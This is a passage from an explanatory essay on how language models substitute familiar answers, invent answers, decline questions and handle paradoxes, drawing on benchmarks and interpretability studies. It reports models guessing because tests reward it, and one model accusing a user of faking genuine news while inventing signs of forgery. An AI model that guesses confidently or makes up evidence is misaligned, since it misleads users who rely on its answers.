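These scores come from a 2023 model and are only indirect evidence of substitution, because a wrong sum in base 9 might be the base-10 answer or might come from a slip in carrying. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a clearer case, using small models trained with reinforcement learning. One problem changed the order of operations so that addition and subtraction came before multiplication and division. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14, but the model still calculated in the standard order. Across a set of problems with changed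 rules, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on ordinary problems.

### Grammar as a misleading cue

The familiar form can be a general sentence pattern rather than a particular text, as Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

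The word "Paris" might suggest France whatever sentence it appears in. To separate the influence of the words from that of the grammar, the researchers trained OLMo 2, a family of open models, on 21,606 sentences in which each kind of fact had its own grammatical template. For example, facts about countries always used one template and facts about genres used another. A model that had only learned which names go together would do equally well with any template.

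The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the pairs correctly in their usual template but only 40% in a template from another subject. It scored 93% when the researchers kept the usual template but replaced key words with their opposites, so reversing the meaning made almost no difference. Random words in the same grammatical pattern lowered the score to 13%. The nonsense question about Paris is therefore an extreme example of how these models behaved.

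The evidence from models already in use is weaker. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging whether a text was positive or negative fell from 69% with templates that suited the task to 36% with others, although the meaning was the same. But the researchers could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on those templates. They also counted a template as suitable if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, and a template could fail this test for reasons unrelated to grammar. They did not test reasoning models.

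### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a new trick question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. Many chatbots recommended walking, which would be good advice for almost any other errand at that distance.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports a test in which Opper, a company that provides access to many models, asked each model ten times whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Five models chose driving every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 never did, including GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but then chose walking. Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% chose driving. In a later Opper poll, *I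 Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models chose walking and 12 chose driving.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 problems with similar traps. Each describes a plan that can't work, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or carrying water in a slotted spoon, but includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the obstacle and declined to work out the plan in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. Eight of the twelve models scored below 30%. The researchers selected prompts that a strong model had already failed, so these figures do not estimate how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

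On 44% of the problems, GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, mentioned the obstacle but went along with the plan anyway. When the researchers asked models about the relevant fact on its own, the models could often supply it, so they had the knowledge but failed to apply it.

Prompts that make a model state the goal before answering seem to help. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times with each of several prompts. The model never answered correctly when given only the question, but was right 85% of the time when the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result. Details about the car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with the four-part prompt alone. When the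 same instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, it was right in 0 of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another.

In both studies, however, driving was always the correct answer, so a prompt that merely made a model favour driving would have looked just as successful. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *The Model Says Walk* by asking models about matching situations with and without the hidden requirement. For example, walking is sensible if the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash.

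They wrote 100 such pairs, in which the two versions differed by a few words at most, and human raters confirmed that the change reversed which choice was better. One pair replaced a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. They scored each model by how often it chose the more demanding option when that option was necessary, minus how often it chose it when it was unnecessary. A model that always recommends driving scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

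Claude Opus 4.6 chose the demanding option every time it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, for a score of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. The human raters scored 0.87, and of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the pairs on which raters largely agreed. The researchers also told four of the models to list the necessary conditions before answering, but this did not clearly improve any of their scores.

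So the models' most common mistake was to apply a requirement that was absent. They still missed real requirements in cases like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues also warn that models may have learned the answer to the original car-wash question from discussions of it. If so, "drive" is now the stock answer, and a question about a gift card is the better test.

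### How the familiar answer wins

On web pages that contain the locker puzzle, the answer is presumably almost always 10. A model learns to associate 10 with the whole text of the puzzle, and the short version keeps most of that text, including the 100 lockers, the row, the person who opens them all and the question at the end. In terms of Bayes' rule, removing the other 98 people makes 10 a worse fit to the input, but 10 can still be the most probable answer because it is so common after similar text. To answer correctly, the model has to give the absence of those sentences more weight than all the text that remains.

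Li and colleagues measured a contest like this in seven open models. They read off the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly and calculated

s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A positive s favours walking and a negative s favours driving. The distance ranged from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where the right choice depends on distance. If a model treated the need to bring the car as decisive, s for the car wash would be negative at every distance and would change little as the distance changed.

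No model behaved that way. In all seven, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same pattern for both errands, and the need to bring the car lowered s by a roughly constant amount:

s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ, where δ is negative

Suppose a model has s = 10 for getting coffee a short distance away, and δ = −6 (both numbers are invented). For the car wash, s is then 4. The need to bring the car has had a large effect, but the model still favours walking by about 55 to 1. The six models that chose walking at 100 metres switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. They would all have answered correctly for a car wash 5 kilometres away, mainly because of the distance.

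The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving even at short distances because its initial preference for walking was weak, not because it gave the requirement more weight. That initial preference was only 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so an average shift of −2.5 was enough to favour driving. These measurements describe how the models' preferences change with the wording, but not the internal steps that produce them. They also exclude any reasoning a model would write before answering. In Opper's test, which required a reason with each answer, GPT-OSS-120B chose driving only once in ten runs.

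### Does pattern matching exclude reasoning?

Malek and colleagues concluded from the altered puzzles that language models "mimic training data rather than performing true reasoning". The argument for a conclusion this strong has several steps:

1. Anyone who reasons through a problem uses its actual conditions, so a change in a decisive condition changes their answer.
2. Language models often give the stock answer even after such a change.
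3. On those problems, therefore, they matched the text to a familiar one and did not reason.
4. Their correct answers to familiar problems come from the same process.
5. So what looks like reasoning in language models is only pattern matching.

There is good evidence that models, at least those up to the first half of 2026, often keep the stock answer after a decisive change to a familiar problem. Whether this means they were not reasoning depends on whether people, who can presumably reason, always respond to such a change. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested this by giving 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios, each with two possible completions, and asking which completion was more likely.

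When soup is on the stove and someone turns on the stove, almost everyone says that the soup gets warmer. When the soup is on the table instead, the intended answer is that it gets colder, but both people and models often got this wrong. They also did well on a question in which someone pushes a wagon and it moves, but tended to go wrong when the person pushing was sitting inside it. People were right 71% of the time overall. Across question types, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the preferences of Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, where 1 would be a perfect match.

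Carelessness does not seem to explain the human errors. A second group of 70 people, who saw the same questions again later in the session, tended to repeat their mistakes, and some defended them. But the questions may have caused some of the errors. A reader might reasonably assume that a story mentions the stove because it has something to do with the soup, and the researchers accept that the scenarios are somewhat ambiguous.

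Studdiford and Lupyan also changed the activity of individual units inside the models. Units that responded to the content of a scenario contributed more to the human-like answers than units that responded to its abstract structure. The researchers conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on pattern matching. The experiment on units could only be done in models, so the evidence for people is that their errors resembled the models' errors. That similarity was weaker in the strongest models, which made fewer errors than people did (DeepSeek R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%).

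If people reason and still make substitution errors, such errors can't prove that a model does not reason. A defender of the argument could reply that people can stop and work a problem out, while models can only match it to familiar ones. The argument then depends mostly on its least secure step, the claim that a model's successes come from the same process as its mistakes. A model could recall one answer and work out another. In a 2023 study of number bases, Wu and colleagues found that models that did better under the usual rules generally also did better under changed ones, which would be surprising if they had only memorised the usual answers. They concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

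Problems with no stock answer are a more direct test. o3 solved 80% of the puzzles that had been moved to a new setting, including puzzles like the one about football fans who change clubs, which has no stock answer. GPT-4 probably hadn't been trained on many of the base-9 sums, but it got most of them right when given some worked examples. These problems were easy, so the results are evidence only that models can do more than recall the answer to a familiar text.

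Finding these answers could still be called pattern matching at a more abstract level, such as recognizing which method tends to suit which kind of problem, but so could much of what people do when they solve problems. If the term is used this broadly, a model can match patterns and still be reasoning, which makes the argument's conclusion much weaker.

The substitution errors still matter. Someone who asks for advice about a car wash usually gets a single, unchecked answer. The simplified puzzles also show that a model can be very good at well-known hard problems and still misread easy ones, so its record on the hard ones doesn't reliably predict how often it will make these errors.

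A model may make a substitution error because it lacks an ability or because it fails to use one it has. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on the altered chessboard, so it may have lacked a general method for checking the moves. Its errors in base 8 almost disappeared after a few worked examples, which suggests that it could already do the arithmetic but had not applied it. A single wrong answer is not enough to identify the cause, but asking the same question in an unfamiliar setting, or adding an example, gives a much better idea.

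## Inventing an answer or declining to give one

A language model may lack a correct answer for different reasons. It may never have learned the fact, such as the birthday of someone few documents mention. The question may be meaningless or rest on a false premise, so there is no fact to learn. Or the event may have happened after the model's training data ended, so the answer exists and may be easy to find elsewhere.

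A good reply to one kind of unfamiliar question is often a bad reply to another. "I don't know" is a good answer when a user asks for an obscure person's birthday. If a user asks why Marie Curie turned down her second Nobel Prize, the same answer leaves them with the false belief that she did. The model should correct that belief, but if it also rejects the premise of a question about last week's earthquake, it may be denying something that happened.

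*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as abstention if it admits ignorance or points out what is wrong with the question. It excludes policy refusals. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well have the information, so its refusal is no evidence of whether it can recognise the limits of its knowledge. Abstentions and policy refusals can be hard to tell apart, since both may begin "I can't help with that", and some researchers call both "refusals".

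### Why guessing pays

In May 2025, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess like this because most tests reward guessing. On an ordinary exam, a wrong answer and a blank both score nothing, so an unsure student should always write something.

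Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. If a model's best answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is c, so answering is better than abstaining whenever c is above 0. A model that guesses 365 people's birthdays at random, each with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, can expect to gain one point.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then

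c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is zero when the model's confidence c equals the threshold t, so answering beats abstaining only when c is above t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) With a confidence of 0.6, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

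| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at confidence 0.3 | At 0.6 | At 0.8 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Two models might both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. Without a penalty, the guesser wins by 70 points to 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guesser scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, and the model that abstained still scores 60.

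Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined mark answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, in which a language model grades replies on a scale, gives "I don't know" partial credit at most, and may still rate it below a fair reply that contains a fabrication. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore tends to teach it to guess. The researchers doubt that adding tests for fabrication would change much while the main tests work this way. They want the main tests to state, in the instructions to each question, a confidence threshold t that reflects the penalty for a wrong answer, because a model has no basis for deciding how cautious to be if the penalty is unstated. The best policy at any stated threshold would then be to answer if confidence exceeds t and otherwise abstain.

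Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and show that errors would arise even if every training document were true. The way answers are scored can explain why models still guess after post-training.

Their proof compares writing true statements with a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones. Take a quiz in which half the items are true statements from the training data and half are random errors. Any language model can sit this quiz if one counts a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The rate of errors in the text that the model writes is then tied to its mistakes in the quiz:

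error rate ≥ 2 × (share of quiz items misclassified) − V/E − δ

V is the number of acceptable replies to a question, and E is the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration, or how far the probabilities it gives to statements differ from how often such statements occur in the training data. Training to predict text tends to make δ small.

If a person never appears in the training data, nothing distinguishes their birthday from the 364 wrong dates, so the model will misclassify half the quiz items. The acceptable replies are the right date and "I don't know", so V is 2 and E is 364. The error rate is at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − δ, or about 0.99 − δ. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because people rarely write that in the documents it learned from.

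For a mixture of famous and obscure people, the researchers use Alan Turing's idea that the share of facts occurring exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much is missing from the sample. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur only once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, these two terms total about 0.02, so the bound is 18% minus δ.

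These bounds apply to facts with no pattern behind them and to models without post-training. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that fabrication is inevitable, because a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else. The scoring of public tests may be the main reason real models don't do something similar, but that is harder to establish. Developers can reward abstention in post-training however public tests are scored, and the large differences between companies in 2026 suggest that some did so much more than others.

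### A default reply that familiar names switch off

Little stops a language model that only continues text from inventing an answer. When Anthropic's researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, without its usual chat format, it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. The model had no information about anyone called Michael Batkin, but sentences like this nearly always end with a sport. When asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, the same model apologised and wrote that it could find no definite record of him.

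Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes the apology to a circuit, a group of features inside the network that strengthen or suppress one another. It works roughly as follows:

1. A user's question activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question is about. They push the model towards an apology.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
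3. If the model has learned a good deal about the person, as it has about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the name also activates "known entity" features. These suppress both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" features.
4. Once nothing pushes towards an apology, the features for Jordan and for sports determine the reply, "basketball".

Claude declines by default and can answer when its "known entity" features activate, rather than starting with an answer and then checking whether it is reliable. The name Michael Batkin activates none of these features, so Claude declines.

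The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. Switching on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin made the model reply that he plays chess. Weakening the same features during the question about Jordan sometimes made it produce words that suggested doubt. Unexpectedly, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Many of the changes also had an effect only when they were much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of what determines the reply.

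The signal depends on the name, so it can fail when a model recognises a person but lacks the fact that the user wants. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous image recognition paper by other people. Some "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known entity" features, the model declined. It also declined, without any intervention, when the question was about a less famous colleague of theirs.

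The risk of an invented answer may be highest for subjects that appeared in the training data often enough for the model to recognise them but not often enough for it to learn much about them, such as an obscure novel by a well-known author. When a name is completely obscure, the model's default of declining to answer stays in place, and when a name is very famous, the model usually has the answer.

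The evidence comes from a few chosen examples in one older model, and Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. But a separate study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), found similar signals with sparse autoencoders. By strengthening these signals, the researchers could make a chat model decline questions about familiar athletes or films, or invent details about unfamiliar ones. They had found the signals in the version of the model without chat training, which had no habit of declining questions. They concluded that the model already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones before chat training, and that chat training then uses this distinction to control when the model declines.

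Kang and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 showed that a model's default reply to unfamiliar questions depends on post-training. A developer who pairs such questions with confident, detailed answers instead of "I don't know" probably teaches the model to produce confident detail whenever it lacks the relevant information. Kalai and colleagues cite a related result by Gekhman and others, in which further training on new facts at first reduced fabrication and later increased it.

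### How often models guessed in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, runs a test of factual recall designed to penalise guessing. The original version, *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions that a language model generated from academic and industry sources. They covered six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and declining leaves the score unchanged. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, a penalty of 1 corresponds to t = 0.5, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

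When the AA-Omniscience test appeared in November 2025, most models would have scored higher by not answering at all. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the highest score was 13. The top score has since risen to 67, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The improvement is larger than the difference between these scores, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October to remove questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

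The company also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all the questions it did not answer correctly.

| Model and setting | Hallucination rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | Original |
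| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 51% | Original |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | October revision |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% | October revision |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% | October revision |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 4% | October revision |

The first two figures come from a comparison Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September, and the third comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. The questions changed in between, so the rise from 51% to 59% may not mean that OpenAI's newer model guesses more. The drop from 92% to 51% is easier to interpret because both models took the same version of the test. GPT-6 Astra guessed far less than GPT-5.6 Sol without losing accuracy, which suggests that developers can reduce a model's guessing without reducing its knowledge.

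A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has one of the lowest rates in the table. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the test, answering 79% of the questions correctly, but it guesses often. Its total of 67 is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. It declined or was partly right on about 9%, which gives a hallucination rate of about 12/21, or 57%.

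Whether this is a fault depends on how heavily wrong answers should be penalised. Compare Fable 5.2 with an imaginary cautious model that gets 30% of the questions right and 3% wrong, and declines the rest. Of the questions it doesn't get right, the cautious model answers only 3/70, or about 4%, wrongly. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, Fable scores 79 − 12 = 67 and the cautious model 30 − 3 = 27. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, as it might in a question about drug doses, Fable scores 79 − 12 × 9 = −29 and the cautious model 30 − 3 × 9 = 3. The comparison assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if told about the higher penalty, and Kalai and colleagues' proposal would test that assumption.

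There are small signs that the main tests are starting to reward models for declining to answer when they would otherwise be wrong. In the October version of Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, which combines tests of coding, science and office work, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding wrong answers for another 5%. A developer who wants to rank highly now has some reason to teach a model to abstain, though still less than to teach it facts.

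### Questions that make no sense

In June 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* about absurd questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had asked OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 replied that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016. It gave the record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter took the answers as evidence that the model didn't understand what it was saying and was unaware that it didn't.

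Other users soon suggested that the questions were not a fair test of what GPT-3 could detect. Willison, in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*, passed on a prompt that told the model to answer "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about real events normally. A text predictor given a quiz-style question tends to continue with a quiz-style answer, since quizzes seldom contain any other kind of reply. The prompt made a rejection one of the expected replies. Later chatbots have had post-training that could have the same effect, so it is more reasonable to expect them to object without a special prompt.

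BullshitBench, which Peter Gostev created in 2026, tests whether language models answer nonsensical questions or decline to. The second version has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. They are less silly than Hofstadter's and harder to spot because they use real technical terms in sensible-looking sentences. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* quotes one about how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings to attribute to the font weight of its invoices, and how much to the colours of its financial dashboards. Analysts often divide up variation in earnings like this, so the form of the question is familiar, but neither factor has any plausible effect.

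Three language models grade each reply. A reply counts as clear pushback if it rejects the question as incoherent, as a partial challenge if it raises some objection but goes along with the premise, and as accepted nonsense if it treats the question as valid. In spring 2026, Arena, a site that ranks AI models, published results for 88 configurations, each a model at a given level of reasoning. The share of replies graded as clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%.

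| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, several agents working together | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| o3 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Larger models generally scored somewhat higher, but size explains little of the variation. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and scored 13%, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, scored 78%. Newer models didn't always score higher than older ones. Google's scores rose from 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% for Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Sonnet 4.6 within a few releases. Other companies' models did not improve as much over the same period, which points to something in Anthropic's post-training, though the results can't show what.

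Longer reasoning often didn't help, and it made results worse in several model families. Arena suggests that training for reasoning rewards a model for solving whatever problem it receives, so the model uses most of the extra reasoning to construct an answer and little to check whether the question should be answered.

The benchmark's own page, *BullshitBench v2* by petergpt, had grown to 156 configurations by May 2026. The newest was the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly pushed back on 34 of the 100 questions, partially challenged 39 and accepted 27. The headline measure counts only clear pushbacks, so the model scored 34%, below GPT-5.4's best result, even though it raised some objection to 73 questions.

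Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on 8,000 of the published replies, argues that the score mixes the ability to detect nonsense with style of response. A model that answers that fonts don't affect earnings, then explains what does, may have understood the question as well as one that rejects it outright. Its reply may also be more useful, but would probably count as only a partial challenge. In addition, one of the three judges is Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model at the top of the table, and the judges agree only about 80% of the time. These problems could move models up or down by several places, but they can hardly explain the difference between 2% and 91%.

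Many of the cases where a model accepts the question look like familiar-form substitution in a new setting. The invoice question is phrased like an ordinary request for analysis, and the model supplies the analysis that usually follows. That analysis is fabricated, because no percentage for the effect of a font could have any basis.

### Missing information and longer reasoning

A question can be unanswerable without containing anything false or absurd. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't say what the dog weighs. Their benchmark, AbstentionBench, combines 20 collections of questions and includes over 35,000 that have no definite answer. Some of these leave out details, while others involve unknown facts, false premises, matters of opinion, unclear requests or recent events.

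The researchers built some of the collections from school mathematics and science problems by removing everything before the final question. For example, a problem might be left with only "How many apples does she have left?", without the story that gives the starting number. The test also includes the answerable originals, so a model can't do well by abstaining every time. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

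AbstentionBench tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. The models declined to answer almost all the questions in one collection with unknown answers, but almost none of the medical questions that had missing details. Larger models were hardly better. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well, on average, as the version with 8 billion. Models that were more accurate on the answerable questions weren't reliably better at abstaining either.

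The researchers compared two reasoning models, versions of Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 with extra training in reasoning, with the ordinary chat models they came from. The extra training raised accuracy but lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training was meant for. When a problem was incomplete, the reasoning models often made up the missing numbers and then solved it correctly from there.

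The researchers cut off the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and forced a final answer, which might have led models to give definite replies while still uncertain. To test this, they varied the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose with more reasoning, but abstention stayed the same on one collection and got worse on another. If the cutoff were the cause, a higher limit should have improved abstention. Results were mixed for OpenAI's o1, where the researchers could set only a general level of effort.

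A second experiment followed one family of models, Tülu 3, through its stages of post-training. Imitating good examples and learning from human preferences both increased abstention on most types of question, but not on those with missing details. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reduced abstention. This reduction is what one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, a model gains nothing by identifying a problem that has no answer. And if every training problem has an answer, checking for flaws never increases the reward.

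The models often did notice, and their written reasoning contained many more expressions of doubt than their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found, from internal activity, that reasoning models register that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. In these cases the signal that the model can't answer is present but has too little influence on the reply, whereas in the failure Anthropic traced in Claude, with the question about Karpathy's papers, a false sign of familiarity suppressed that signal.

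If a model has detected that it can't answer reliably, instructions may be enough to make it decline. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. They doubted that this would fix the underlying weakness, and it can't help when a model has misclassified a partly familiar name as a well-known one.

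These models are old, but a more recent and broader study suggests that the problem remains. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how over 30 models answered from supplied documents that contained deliberate flaws, in 176 variations. When several documents were involved, even leading models declined correctly less than half the time. Neither size nor longer reasoning improved the results. The study also found that noticing a flaw and identifying its type are separate skills, and that training can improve them.

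### True events that a model takes for false

A model's stored knowledge stops at its cutoff, the date its training data ends, but people keep using the model for months or years afterward. The most common resulting error is giving old information as if it were current. Kirichenko and colleagues' test collection included questions whose correct answers had changed since the models' cutoffs, so the right response was to abstain or warn the user. Models that answered the other questions more accurately tended to abstain less on these, perhaps because they recalled the old answers more clearly.

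Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found the same error in chatbots in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate and reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure, including on subjects that affect people's rights and benefits.

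The opposite error is to reject a true report because it conflicts with what the model has learned. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy described a conversation with Gemini 3, which Google had let him try before its release. The model denied that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles, pictures and encyclopedia entries from that year, it responded that he had faked them with AI and pointed to details that supposedly gave them away. He then realised that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the date and corrected its answer.

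This anecdote covers only one conversation, and Karpathy suspected that his early version of the model had outdated instructions. Still, it clearly shows how a sound method can give a false result. The model wrongly assumed that the year was 2024. If it had been, articles dated 2025 would have been fakes, and looking for signs of forgery would have been sensible. Because of that assumption, the model fabricated evidence, claiming to find signs of forgery in genuine pictures.

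A model relying only on stored knowledge can't distinguish a false premise from a true event after its training cutoff. Full Fact's report mentions Prime Minister Andy Burnham. A model whose training data end in 2025 has learned that Keir Starmer is prime minister, so a question about Prime Minister Burnham presents the same problem as the question about Curie's refused prize. In both, the user assumes something that contradicts what the model has learned.

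This limits what training against false premises can achieve. A model that learns to challenge every claim that conflicts with its training data will do well on questions like the one about Curie, but it will also deny more real events. The claim about Burnham could have become true since the cutoff, because prime ministers change every few years, whereas Curie's acceptance of the prize in 1911 can't change. A model given today's date and its own cutoff can therefore correct the question about Curie and say that its information about Burnham may be out of date. It has to search to find out whether the claim about Burnham is true.

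## Paradoxes and self-referring statements

In *Paradoxes*, Norton defines a paradox as an argument that moves quickly from harmless-looking assumptions, through seemingly acceptable reasoning, to an absurd or impossible conclusion. One example is a robot called HAL that repairs exactly those robots that do not repair themselves. If HAL repairs itself, it repairs a robot it should leave alone, and if it doesn't, it fails to repair one it should. No robot could fit this description, although it sounds like an ordinary job.

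Language models can repeat the standard explanations of famous paradoxes such as "This sentence is false." A less familiar input is a variant, such as a set of statements that refer to one another in a circle but have a solution. A model's response to a variant, like its response to an altered riddle, can show whether it is working from the actual statements or from the well-known ones they resemble.

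### Contradictions, paradoxes and solvable circles

Suppose three people each make one statement:

- A: "B's statement is true."
- B: "C's statement is false."
- C: "A's statement is false, and B's is true."

This has a solution, although it looks like a paradox. If C's statement were true, B's would also be true, because C vouches for it. But B says that C's statement is false, so C's statement must be false. That makes B's statement true, which makes A's true. These values are consistent with C's statement being false, because C wrongly says that A's is false.

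An assignment of "true" or "false" to each statement is consistent if each statement is marked true exactly when what it claims holds under that assignment. Cases that are easy to confuse differ in how many consistent assignments they have. In the table, x is the truth value of the whole sentence, r is whether it is raining, and a, b and c are the truth values of the three speakers' statements.

| Example | Condition | Consistent values |
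|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: "It is raining and it is not raining" | x = (r and not r) | One: false |
| Liar: "This sentence is false" | x = not x | None |
| Truth-teller: "This sentence is true" | x = x | Two: true or false |
| The three speakers | a = b; b = not c; c = (not a and b) | One: a and b true, c false |

An ordinary contradiction is false regardless of the facts. The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", can't consistently be true or false, because each value implies the other. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", can consistently be either, and there is no reason to prefer one value over the other.

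### Settling truth values step by step

In 1975 the philosopher Saul Kripke described a way to work out the truth of statements about truth. Every statement starts as "unknown". Each round recalculates every statement using the values from the previous round, and the process ends when nothing changes. An "and" statement becomes false once either part is false, becomes true once both parts are true, and otherwise stays unknown. Statements that get a value this way are called grounded, and the rest are called ungrounded.

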